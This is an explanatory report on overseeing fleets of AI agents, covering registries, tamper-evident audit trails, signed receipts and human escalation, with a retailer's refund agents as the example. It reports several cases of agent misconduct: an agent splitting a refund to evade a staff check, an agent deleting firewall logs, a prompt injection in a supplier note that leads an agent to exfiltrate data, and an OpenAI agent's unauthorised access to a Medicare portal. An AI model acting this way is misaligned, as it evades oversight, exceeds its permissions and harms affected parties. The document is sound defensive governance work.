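Agent platforms can supply another list, because they create agents and store their settings. But a platform's registry will omit agents that run elsewhere unless someone connects them to it. A company with agents on three platforms needs a single registry that covers all three, or a department approved for 50 agents could run 50 on each.

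None of these lists is complete, but comparing two of them gives an estimate of how many agents both missed. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and count how many fish in a second catch are marked.

Suppose network traffic reveals 120 agents and credentials reveal 100, with 80 agents on both lists. The network search therefore found 80 percent of the agents on the credentials list. If it also found 80 percent of all agents, its 120 agents are 80 percent of the total:

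Total = 120 × 100 / 80 = 150

Together, the two searches found 140 agents and missed about ten, for a total of about 150. If all 110 registry entries describe agents that are still running, the registry covers about 73 percent of the total. If ten of those entries are for agents that the company has shut down, coverage is about 67 percent.

The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make an agent more likely to be on the other, which is rarely true. An agent built by the IT department has a company account and uses the company network, so both searches will probably find it. Both will probably miss an employee's agent that runs on a personal laptop with a personal subscription. Suppose the company has 50 such agents in addition to the 150. The searches would return the same results and the estimate would still be 150, but the true total would be 200 and the registry would cover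 55 percent. When the sources tend to find and miss the same agents, the estimate is best read as a minimum.

Some errors push the estimate up instead. If the two lists use different names for the same agent and staff miss eight of the 80 matches, the estimate rises to 167. The estimate will also be too high if the two sources search different parts of the company, because they will share few agents. Chance matters little by comparison, since with these numbers it would usually move the estimate only between about 142 and 158.

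A thorough search of a few randomly chosen teams is a useful check because it doesn't rely on the two lists being independent. Staff would interview each team, inspect its computers and accounts, and see how many of its agents are in the registry. If they find 20 agents and 11 have entries, coverage is about 55 percent. With so small a sample, the true figure could be anywhere from about a third to three-quarters, but the result would still give the company reason to doubt any claim that the registry is nearly complete.

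The overall percentage also gives an agent that summarises meetings the same weight as one that sends money. The retailer can measure coverage much better for agents that send money. If the payment system accepts only individual agent credentials and limits refunds from staff accounts, its list of credentials should include nearly every agent that can issue refunds at scale. The retailer should therefore insist on complete coverage of agents that send money before any expansion, and can tolerate gaps among agents that only read public documents.

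### Short-lived, embedded and forgotten agents

Searches often miss agents that run only briefly. An hourly scan has a 5 percent chance of catching an agent that runs once for three minutes. The software that starts such agents should therefore record each one at launch and keep the record after the agent stops.

Agents that start other agents are harder to control. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that operators can't always see these sub-agents or the chains of delegation behind them. Suppose a refund agent can pay out $2,000 an hour. If it starts five others, each of those starts five more, and all of them inherit the original limits, the 31 agents can together pay out $62,000 an hour. The first agent's registry entry should therefore cap the number of its descendants and set one spending limit that they all share. The agencies also advise organisations to prohibit agents from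 changing their own permissions. Agents should delegate work without approval only if the delegation has an expiry time and leaves a record of who granted what.

Purchased software can add agents without the buyer deciding to add them. For example, the supplier of the retailer's accounting software might switch on an agent that schedules payments. The retailer may not know which model the agent uses and probably can't issue its key. Respondents to the MAS consultation asked how to handle such embedded AI, and the regulator holds firms accountable for third-party AI in the services they deliver. If a firm can't reduce the risk to an acceptable level, it should consider limiting, suspending or replacing the service, as The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* reports.

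The retailer can do much of this through contracts that require suppliers to give notice before adding an agent and to provide a setting that turns it off. The registry entry should state which facts only the supplier knows. The six cyber agencies also recommend a separate registry of third-party components and a list of approved tools and versions. Attackers sometimes publish a malicious tool under a name similar to a genuine tool's, so an entry should identify the publisher and version as well as the name.

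Most inaccurate entries result from small changes that nobody records, such as an owner changing jobs or an engineer forgetting to remove a permission added for a weekend. If 2 percent of entries become inaccurate each month and nobody corrects them, more than a fifth will be wrong after a year. Software should fill in fields such as permissions and last use from the running systems. Owners still need to confirm each agent's purpose, and an agent whose owner has left should lose its credentials unless somebody takes it over within a few days.

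The agencies recommend that agents prove cryptographically that they are running the expected, unmodified code. An agent can pass this check even after a supplier replaces the model it calls, because the retailer's own code has not changed. The retailer should therefore ask for a fixed model version where the supplier offers one, and otherwise record that the version can change without notice.

The agencies also advise organisations to compare the registry periodically with the agents that are running. The comparison should cover names as well as totals, because 50 entries and 50 running agents could include five obsolete entries and five unregistered agents. Staff should investigate the unregistered agents and cancel any keys that the obsolete entries still hold.

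### No entry, no credential

An organisation can enforce the registry by refusing credentials to any unregistered agent. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend denying access to any agent or key not in the registry. MAS presented a similar idea for finance in July 2026 with an industry white paper on checking agents' actions before they take effect. The Business Times' *How banks in Singapore put agentic AI to work* lists whether the agent is "recognised, registered" among the checks.

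The rule still misses agents that work under an employee's login, and it doesn't ensure that an entry is accurate. Someone in a hurry could enter "customer support" as the purpose of an agent that also changes bank details. The system that issues credentials should therefore grant only the permissions listed in the entry, which gives people a reason to list every permission the agent needs.

Removing an entry may not stop an agent immediately either. In the agencies' example of a compromised support agent, the system kept relying on permissions that it had checked only at the start. A refund agent whose token lasts eight hours could pay out another $16,000 after staff delete its entry, compared with at most $500 if the token lasts 15 minutes. Checking the registry before every payment would prevent this, but payments would then stop whenever the registry was unavailable. For refunds, stopping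 is usually better than paying without a check, since most customers can wait an hour for their money.

The registry also becomes a target for attack, because anyone who can add an entry can obtain a working credential. The people who build agents should not be able to approve entries for their own agents, and the retailer should log every change to the registry.

Customers' own agents fall outside the rule. When a shopper's agent asks the retailer for a refund, the retailer can't inspect the agent's model or permissions. Booth and colleagues' initial work excludes external agents from untrusted sources. MAS is trying to fill this gap in finance with a "Know Your Agent" protocol, which would help firms establish an outside agent's identity, authority and mandate. The Business Times' *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds* reports that when MAS's managing director,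 Chia Der Jiun, announced the plan in November 2026, he advised people against giving personal agents the logins to their financial accounts. A bank that sees only the customer's login can't tell whether the customer or an agent is moving the money.

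## The audit trail

The audit trail records the actions of each refund agent, whose permissions are listed in the registry. Approvers use the trail when customer service asks for more agents, and investigators use it when money goes missing. Both need to know who authorised an action, what information the agent received, what it did and what happened next.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) calls this chain "decision–action lineage" and traces it from the source data to the effect of the action. It distinguishes a model's output, an agent's decision and an agent's action. The retailer should too, because a model can recommend a refund that the agent never requests, and an agent can request one that the payment system rejects.

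### The record of one refund

Suppose refund-017 pays a customer $85 for a broken coffee grinder. The finance director has approved 50 agents with a $100 limit, and staff must confirm any refund above $80, so two approvals cover this payment. A minimal record could look like this:

| Question | Field | Entry | System that writes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorised it? | Approval of the fleet | No. 31: 50 agents, $100 limit, until 30 November | Approval system |
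| | Approval of this refund | A named employee, 14:02:11, for $85 to the card used for order 58213 | Approval system |
| | Policy version | Refund policy 7 | Policy engine |
| What did the agent see? | Inputs | The order, the customer's message, a photograph, a fraud score | Tools that supplied them |
| What did it do? | Agent and configuration | refund-017, with its model release and version of instructions | Authorisation service |
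| | Action and details | Send $85 to that card, 14:02:14 | Payment system |
| What followed? | Result | Paid at 14:02:15; no dispute after 30 days | Payment and complaints systems |

Every system also stamps its entry with the same case number, so an investigator can link the entries. The policy version matters because a refund that breaks today's policy may have been allowed in October.

The last column follows Zhao (2026), who argues in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that checking a claim about an agent requires first naming the records that would settle it and who writes them. In an invented case, a firm claims that a person approves every external email. Its agent sends a document to a press address after someone clicks "confirm" in the agent's chat window, but the server that issues approvals has no approval for that email. Only the agent's own interface recorded the click, so the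 firm's claim fails.

The retailer should therefore take approvals from a separate system and tie each one to an amount and a card. Otherwise an agent could get approval for $85 and send $95. These details are easy to leave out. Zhao points out that a draft internet standard for agent identity requires logs to include the action requested but not specifics such as the recipient. A log that met this minimum could record that refund-017 sent a refund but omit the amount and the recipient.

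### Detecting changes to the log

An agent that can write to its own log can hide its mistakes there. The hypothetical patching agent was able to delete firewall logs because nobody had removed its permission to do so. At the retailer, the systems around the agent should write the entries, and the agent's credentials should give it no access to the log storage. Even append-only access would be too much, because the agent could add false entries.

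That leaves the administrators, who can usually change anything. A hash chain makes their changes visible. Software computes a digest of each record, a short value that depends on everything in the record, and includes the previous record's digest in the calculation. Real systems use a function such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same digest. A toy rule is enough to show how the chain works: multiply the previous digest by 7, add the refund in dollars and keep the last three digits. Starting from 200, three refunds give:

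| Record | Refund | Previous digest | Calculation | Digest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $45 | 200 | 1,400 + 45 = 1,445 | 445 |
| 2 | $60 | 445 | 3,115 + 60 = 3,175 | 175 |
| 3 | $85 | 175 | 1,225 + 85 = 1,310 | 310 |

If an administrator changes the second refund to $90, the digest for record 2 should be 205, but the log still has 175, so the check fails there. If the administrator also corrects that digest, the check fails at record 3, whose digest was calculated using 175. Deleting record 2 also breaks the chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a design for controlling agents from outside the machine they run on. Its verifier reports the first break and whether it is a gap in the numbering, a wrong link to the previous record or a changed record.

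But the administrator can make the whole chain consistent again by also changing record 3's digest to 520. Deleting record 3 is even easier, because the first two records form a valid chain by themselves. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI agents that design genomes, acknowledges both weaknesses in the system's log. Someone outside the administrators' control can detect such tampering if they hold the latest digest and the number of records. If the retailer's auditor received "3 records, 310" last night, they could detect either change to those three records.

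None of this helps with a refund that was never logged. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a proposal for tamper-evident logs of agents' work, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. Zhao cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues in which a hash chain over an agent system's own log caught none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside that system caught all 28. The retailer already has an outside log in its payment system, which records every refund.

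| What happened | Chain alone | Chain, with latest digest held elsewhere | Comparison with payment system |
|---|---|---|---|
| One amount changed | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Amount changed and later digests recalculated | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Last record deleted | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Refund never logged | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Approver's name changed and later digests recalculated | Missed | Caught | Missed |

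The retailer needs both protections. Every night, software can compare all 24,000 of the day's refunds with the log to find payments without log entries and log entries without payments.

### Signed receipts

An ordinary log shows that the retailer paid $85, but it may not show why the retailer's software allowed the payment. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, June 2026) proposes recording the reason in a governance receipt. In the paper's framework, AgentBound, a service outside the agent checks each action before it happens. The service consults the agent's permissions, rules signed by the agent's owner, and a description of what the action does on the target system, including whether it is reversible. Each produces a verdict of permit, review or deny, and the service applies the strictest one.

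For the coffee grinder, the permissions allow any refund up to $100, but the owner's rules require review above $80. The receipt would contain the proposed refund, the version of each set of rules, the separate verdicts, the final decision to review and the requirement for human approval. The agent signs the receipt first. The service then signs the whole receipt, including the agent's signature, so any later change to either part is detectable. An auditor with the public keys and the old rules can rerun the decision and check whether the result is the same.

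Running the decision again shows that the service applied its rules correctly to the inputs it had, but if the fraud score was wrong, the auditor will get the same wrong answer. The service creates the receipt before the payment, so the retailer also needs the payment system's record of what happened next. Kaul and colleagues assume that the signing keys are safe and that no action can bypass the service. The retailer could enforce the second assumption by having the payment system refuse any refund without a valid receipt.

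Kaul and colleagues describe a benchmark but leave the experiments to future work. The benchmark would measure how often the service decides correctly, how many violations get past it, how many receipts verify and how much delay the checks add. AgentBound is a reasonable design, but there is no evidence yet of how it performs at thousands of refunds an hour. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes a different arrangement, in which the party receiving an action attests to the receipt. For a refund, that could be the company that processes the card payment.

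### Actions and explanations

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act. In *Think Before You Act*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) propose that agents consult a set of rules before every consequential action, and they treat the written reasoning as the record that auditors will read. However, they acknowledge that the same question about the rules can produce different decisions on different runs. Asking refund-017 tomorrow why it paid for the grinder would therefore produce a new explanation, which may have little to do with what happened today.

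Even reasoning written at the time is weaker evidence than a tool call. A tool call is the instruction that the payment system received, and the payment system has its own copy. The reasoning comes from the model under investigation, and nothing outside that model confirms that the reasoning describes what led to the action. Suppose refund-017 writes that the photograph shows a cracked lid, but the image store has no record of the agent opening the photograph. The investigator should trust the image store's records over the agent's reasoning. A dishonest customer's message can also distort both the agent's decision and its explanation.

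The agent's reasoning is still worth keeping, labelled as its own account. It is most useful when it is incriminating, as when an agent writes that it will split a $150 refund in two to avoid the staff check. The retailer should investigate such a statement at once, but a harmless-sounding explanation is very weak evidence that the agent acted properly.

### The reconstruction test

A department can have all these records and still be unable to explain a refund, perhaps because the case numbers don't match or only one engineer understands the log. The gate should therefore test the trail by using it:

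1. Software picks past refunds at random from the payment system's list. If it picked them from the audit trail, it could never select a refund that was missing from the trail.
2. Someone outside the customer-service and engineering teams receives the payment reference and read-only access to the trail.
3. Within 15 minutes, this examiner must answer the four questions and point to a record for each answer. The agent's own account doesn't count.
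4. A missing or contradictory record is a failure, even if the refund itself was correct.

The last rule concerns the quality of the trail and doesn't establish that the agent did anything wrong. Zhao separates the two by allowing three verdicts on a claim: supported, contradicted or undecidable. If the approval system lost an hour of data, whether staff approved the refunds from that hour is undecidable. But if the log is complete, a single $85 refund with no approval contradicts the claim that staff approve every refund above $80.

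The time limit should reflect how quickly the retailer needs answers during a failure. The pass rate should depend on how many unexplained refunds the retailer can tolerate. This means the pass rate should rise as the fleet grows. With 50 agents, if the retailer can explain 95 percent of refunds from the trail, 1,200 a day remain unexplained, worth $72,000. With 200 agents, the same rate would leave 4,800 a day, worth $288,000. To keep the number at 1,200, the retailer would need to explain 98.75 percent.

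Zhao does not discuss sampling, but the sample size can be calculated with basic statistics. If examiners can reconstruct a share *p* of all refunds, the chance that they can reconstruct every one of *n* randomly chosen refunds is *p*ⁿ. If they can reconstruct no more than 95 percent, the trail has less than a 5 percent chance of passing a test of 59 refunds that allows no failures. The total number of refunds barely affects this result.

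The weakness of such a small test is that it also fails good trails. Larger samples can allow a few failures and still keep out the bad ones:

| Refunds sampled | Failures allowed | Most examiner time, at 15 minutes each | Chance that a 98 percent trail passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 15 hours | 30% |
| 93 | 1 | 23 hours | 44% |
| 181 | 4 | 45 hours | 70% |

The retailer should probably choose the largest of these, because a department that fails unfairly will soon lose respect for the test. Proving 98.75 percent takes at least 239 refunds with no failures, or up to 60 hours of work, which is modest for a decision about $5.76 million a day.

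A random sample of 59 would include only about three refunds above $80, so those refunds need their own sample. A department that fails should have to fix the cause before the retailer draws a new sample. If it could try again without fixing anything, a 95 percent trail would have a 40 percent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

The examiners need testing too. Zhao proposes planting known violations, deleting some of the records, and seeing whether examiners reach the right verdict and how long they take. Zhao has not yet run this experiment. The retailer could run this test on a copy of its log.

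### What EU law requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring once the system is in use. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, the Act also lists minimum log contents, including the time of each use and the people who verified the result.

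*Article 19* of the Act requires providers to keep these logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control, and other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, can change the period.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed all three duties. They apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. TechTarget's *How governance as code controls AI agent risk* still gives the old date of 2 August 2026.

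High-risk systems already in use before these dates are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Running ten times as many copies of an old system may not count as a design change, so an organisation could greatly expand its deployment without becoming legally required to log it.

The retailer's refund agents probably aren't high-risk, but an agent that screened its job applicants probably would be. Zhao observes that even for high-risk systems, Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. A company could therefore comply with it and still fail the reconstruction test.

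### Storage, privacy and unread logs

Photographs the agent saw take up far more storage than the text in the audit trail. If the text records for one refund take up 20 kilobytes, 50 agents produce about half a gigabyte a day, or 88 gigabytes in six months. Adding a three-megabyte photograph to each refund raises the six-month total to about 13 terabytes. The retailer can leave photographs in the system that already holds them and put only a digest of each in the trail, provided that system keeps the photographs for as long as the trail is kept.

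Privacy is a harder problem, because a trail detailed enough to explain every refund also contains customers' names, purchases and complaints. *Actions with Receipts* (2026), on replayable audits of agents, calls for access controls, data minimisation and retention limits. Deleting old records would normally break a hash chain. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by encrypting sensitive content, storing it separately and calculating the chain from digests of it. The operator can then erase the content without breaking the chain. After that, the retailer could still prove that the agent made a decision, but not what the agent had seen, so it should keep the content until the period for disputes has passed.

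Audit trails are probably most often wasted because nobody reads them. Staff can't read the whole trail, but the nightly comparison with the payment system covers every refund automatically, and live alarms can flag sudden changes. The reconstruction test gives people a reason to open the log before an emergency. The retailer should also run a smaller version of the test between expansions, because a software update can stop a field from being recorded without affecting refunds.

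## Escalation to people

The retailer's audit trail records that an employee approved an $85 refund at 14:02:11, but not whether she looked at the photograph first. Escalation to a person fails if nobody answers, or if the person who answers lacks the facts or has stopped paying attention. All three failures become more likely when the number of agents grows tenfold.

### From trigger to default

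The retailer needs separate paths for approving a single refund, for dealing with an alarm about the agents' behaviour, and for telling outsiders that an agent has affected them:

| | Approval of one refund | Alarm about behaviour | Notice to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | High fraud score, or a photograph that doesn't match the order | Refunds to newly added cards triple within ten minutes | Evidence that an agent took, changed or exposed something belonging to someone else |
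| First person | Refund reviewer on duty | Payments engineer on call | Incident manager |
| Information shown | Exact amount and card, the customer's recent refunds, the rule that applied | Agents involved, money paid so far, latest change to the model or instructions | Who is affected, what happened, what is still unknown |
| Time allowed | 30 minutes | 10 minutes | 24 hours |
| Next person | Shift supervisor, for 30 minutes | Head of payments, for 10 minutes | Chief operating officer, for 12 hours |
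| Default if nobody answers | Hold the refund | Pause the agents involved | Send the notice |

The software around the agents should detect the triggers for escalation, because an agent that misjudges a refund may also misjudge whether to ask for help. In Help Net Security's *What happens when AI agent governance is missing at scale*, Gourab Basu, head of engineering at the software vendor meshIQ, makes this point using a rule that a person must confirm refunds above $100. Putting the rule only in the agent's prompt does not enforce it, whereas a runtime check can hold the payment.

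Designers easily forget the last three rows of the table. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) defines an escalation by who must respond, what they must do, when and through which channel. The paper calls for fallback mechanisms, but its sample settings for an email agent include no time limit and no second approver. If the approver were on holiday, the email would presumably wait until she came back.

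The time allowed for responding to an alarm should depend on how much money could leave before someone responds. 200 agents could pay out up to $400,000 an hour, so waiting 20 minutes for two people could cost up to about $133,000. Finance has agreed to risk $1 million in a single failure, which leaves 2 hours and 10 minutes for the monitors to detect the fault. A doubtful refund can wait longer, because the retailer loses no money while it holds the payment.

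### Continue or stop

If nobody answers, the system can go ahead or hold the action. Holding a refund is cheaper when its value multiplied by the chance that it is wrong exceeds the cost of the delay. If a delay costs $3 in phone calls and lost goodwill, the retailer should hold a $60 refund when the chance of error is above 5 percent. Ordinary refunds have a much lower chance of error, but the triggers are supposed to pick out doubtful ones.

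Fraud is a stronger reason to hold unanswered requests. If they went through automatically, a fraudster could submit hundreds of doubtful claims at once and collect on any that reviewers didn't reach.

Holding requests until a reviewer responds also causes delays. Suppose 200 agents escalate 80 refunds an hour and no reviewer turns up for an eight-hour night shift. If the agents continue by default, they pay out 640 unchecked refunds, worth about $38,400, whereas stopping by default leaves 640 customers waiting for the day shift. If that shift can handle 96 requests an hour while 80 new ones arrive, it will need 40 hours to clear the backlog.

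Stopping some agents is more dangerous than letting them continue. If the retailer pauses an agent that blocks stolen cards, thieves can use the cards. Pausing an agent halfway through moving customer records could leave them split between two systems. These agents should default to a safe state that engineers have chosen in advance, such as finishing the current record and starting no more.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which an automated check reviews the agent's riskier actions, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. If the check refuses three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the system asks the user what to do. If the agent is running with no way to ask a user, the system ends the process.

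### What the approver sees

An agent's request for permission can look harmless because the evidence against it lies in earlier steps. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor, who is an approved recipient, and the permission prompt contains nothing suspicious.

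Eighty unpaid volunteers recruited through social media each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Twenty volunteers were assigned to each of four approval screens.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's original rule and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
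| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Stating the combined effect may have helped further. After adjustment, it did 7.9 percentage points better than the full log, but the range ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. They may do worse at work, where far fewer than half of requests are unsafe.

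The retailer's reviewers need to see the relevant history next to the request. An $85 refund looks routine until the reviewer learns that it is the customer's fourth this week and goes to a card added yesterday. Software has to connect those facts first. Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 89.2 percent of violations in a separate test, so a reviewer would get no warning about the rest.

### How many reviewers the expansion needs

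Suppose the triggers send 2 percent of refunds to reviewers, who spend five minutes on each:

| | Today | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds a day | 9,600 | 96,000 |
| Escalated refunds a day | 192 | 1,920 |
| Hours of review a day | 16 | 160 |
| Reviewers, at six working hours each | 3 | 27 |

Confirming every refund above $80 as well would double the work and take 54 reviewers.

Twenty-seven reviewers are too few even for the escalated refunds alone. The refunds take 160 hours of work a day and the reviewers supply 162, enough to keep seven people on duty for 18 hours and six people for the remaining six hours. Six people can handle 72 requests an hour, but 80 arrive, so the queue grows by 48 over those six hours. Seven people then need 12 hours to clear it.

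Queues form even when there is enough capacity on average, because requests arrive in bunches and some take much longer than others. For a single reviewer, queueing theory gives a simple formula if requests arrive at random and review times vary widely:

Average wait = review time × busy share / (1 − busy share)

With five-minute reviews, a reviewer who is busy two-thirds of the time keeps requests waiting ten minutes on average. At 90 percent busy the wait is 45 minutes, and at 95 percent it is 95 minutes. Teams do better because a request can go to whoever is free. The equivalent formula for teams, known as Erlang C, gives these results:

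| Agents | Reviewers on duty | Busy share | Average wait | Reviewers needed each day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 67% | 10 minutes | 4 |
| 50 | 2 | 83% | 11 minutes | 8 |
| 200 | 7 | 95% | 13 minutes | 28 |
| 200 | 8 | 83% | 2 minutes | 32 |
| 200 | 9 | 74% | 40 seconds | 36 |

The eighth person on duty cuts the average wait from 13 minutes to two and gives the retailer some protection against an unexpected rise in escalations. If a model update raised the rate from 2 to 2.2 percent, 88 requests would arrive each hour. Eight people could keep up, but seven would fall further behind all day.

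The approvers should therefore require a staffing plan before they allow more agents. The plan should take the escalation rate and review time from the first agents' records, list how many people will be on duty each hour, include cover for sickness, and link the number of agents to the number of reviewers. Each agent produces 0.4 escalations an hour, so one reviewer can support at most 30 agents. If only six reviewers arrive for a shift, the retailer should run well under 180 agents until more arrive.

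Such a plan may change the case for expanding. Having 32 reviewers every day takes about 45 employees working five-day weeks. At $25 an hour for eight paid hours, the 32 reviewers cost $6,400 a day. Unless the estimated savings already account for these wages, they take up more than a quarter of the $24,000 a day that 200 agents save at 25 cents a refund.

### Approval by habit

A reviewer with enough time may still approve almost everything. Anthropic has published the most data on this, from people using Claude Code. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how often they let the agent work without asking permission at all, based on all interactive sessions by people who signed up after 19 September 2025.

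New users turned on full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of work steps compared with 5 percent for new users. They may have moved from approving each step to general supervision, rather than become careless. Anthropic also notes that manual approval was the default, so some users may just have changed the settings to suit their preferences.

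Users nearly always give Claude Code permission when it asks. Anthropic first reported an acceptance rate of 93 percent, then 97 percent in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are probably harmless, so a careful user would approve most of them too.

Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked in a test environment and didn't know which behaviour the experiment measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The testers had no code of their own at risk, which may have made them careless, and those with long sessions may have differed from the rest. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in showing that its automated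 check was better. Still, these flaws alone can't easily explain such a low refusal rate. A refund reviewer who spends five minutes on each case would reach 50 cases in just over four hours.

Code reviewers show a similar pattern over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes written by AI agents, 11,429 reviews in all. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9 to 42.4 percent and the number of comments per review fell by 22 percent. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half to 13.5 hours in the later half, perhaps because backlogs grew. The approval rate for human-written changes in the same projects did not rise.

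Yu and colleagues think habit best explains these results, but they did not measure whether the agents' code improved. Better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments, so the study is weaker evidence of habit than Anthropic's experiment.

Automation bias is excessive reliance on automated output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI. They were less likely to correct mistakes when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. If the retailer lets people approve with one click but requires a written reason to reject, it encourages them to approve.

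The size of the bias varies between groups. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. People abandoned their own answer for incorrect AI advice at a rate of 3.9 percent in one group and 9.0 percent in the other. The study did not test how often people miss a problem when they receive no advice, which is a common risk for someone approving refunds.

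### Keeping reviewers alert

One response is to ask people fewer, larger questions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39 percent of its plans but only 3 percent of its permission prompts. This suggests that people examine plans more closely, although they may also reject a safe plan because they want something different. The retailer could combine 12 doubtful refunds to the same card into one decision. It could also tighten its triggers to escalate only 1 percent of refunds, which would halve the review time, but it should then check a random sample of the refunds that no longer reach a reviewer.

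The retailer can measure reviewers' attention by planting test cases. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control whose timing, effectiveness and failures should be evaluated directly. Suppose the retailer adds 20 fake faulty refunds a day, which take 100 minutes a day to review and which the payment system will never pay. If reviewers catch 126 of 140 in a week, their true catch rate is probably between 84 and 94 percent. Anthropic's experiment shows that planted cases can reveal inattention, but it doesn't show that they correct it, and reviewers may learn to recognise them. Yu and colleagues also suggest rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals, though they didn't test either idea.

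Automated first review has the most evidence. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 89 percent of the planted commands. It caught 800 that testers had approved and missed only six that testers had refused. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with auto mode. The experiment is better evidence than this comparison, because users in the real sessions had chosen their own mode and an AI model did the grading.

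Real mistakes are harder to catch than planted ones, and catching more of them means more false alarms. In an earlier test, Anthropic measured a fast first filter alone and then with a slower second check on whatever the filter flagged. If the same false-alarm rates applied to 96,000 refunds a day, people would have this much extra work:

| Automated check | Real overreaching actions missed | Harmless actions flagged | False alarms a day | Hours to review them |
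|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 6.6% | 8.5% | 8,160 | 680 |
| Both stages | 17% | 0.4% | 384 | 32 |

The retailer could not staff the first option, so it would have to accept the higher miss rate. Anthropic had only 52 real examples, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. Refunds may also produce quite different errors from software commands.

An automated reviewer can also share the agent's faults, especially if both use the same model. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its automated check so that the agent can't use them to get something approved. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. The retailer could sensibly let software clear routine cases, send unusual or expensive ones to people, and plant test cases for both.

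### The Medicare portal and notice to outsiders

Outsiders can't respond to an incident that nobody has told them about. In June 2026, an agent run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was researching medical spending when it gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information. The dates below come mainly from documents that Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes:

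| Date in Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent accesses the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing old agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email, almost 36 hours later |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the security weakness |
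| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber officials learn of the incident |

The government received no notice for 83 days. Slow detection accounts for up to 54 of them, and OpenAI then took at least 29 days to send an email. During that time, OpenAI knew about a weakness that the agency had no chance to fix. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before notifying the government, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the email.

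The choice of inbox caused further delay. Kwon said in KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* that staff had treated the matter as technical and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. Services Australia checked the inbox only once a day, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

"Our response here was not good enough," Kwon told the hearing, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. He said OpenAI would now notify affected parties even before it fully understood an incident. OpenAI had recently alerted the New South Wales government to another breach within 48 hours. He attributed this to live monitoring of training, KBC reports.

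The retailer should send a notice by default when its deadline passes, and correct it later if necessary. Early notices may be wrong, and too many false ones would teach recipients to ignore them, but a first notice to the operator of an affected system can be short and private, and can state what the sender doesn't yet know. The retailer should keep a named contact and phone number for each bank, payment company and supplier its agents deal with, and call the next person on the list if nobody acknowledges the message. It should also tell customers whose money went to the wrong card, even if engineers are still looking for the cause.

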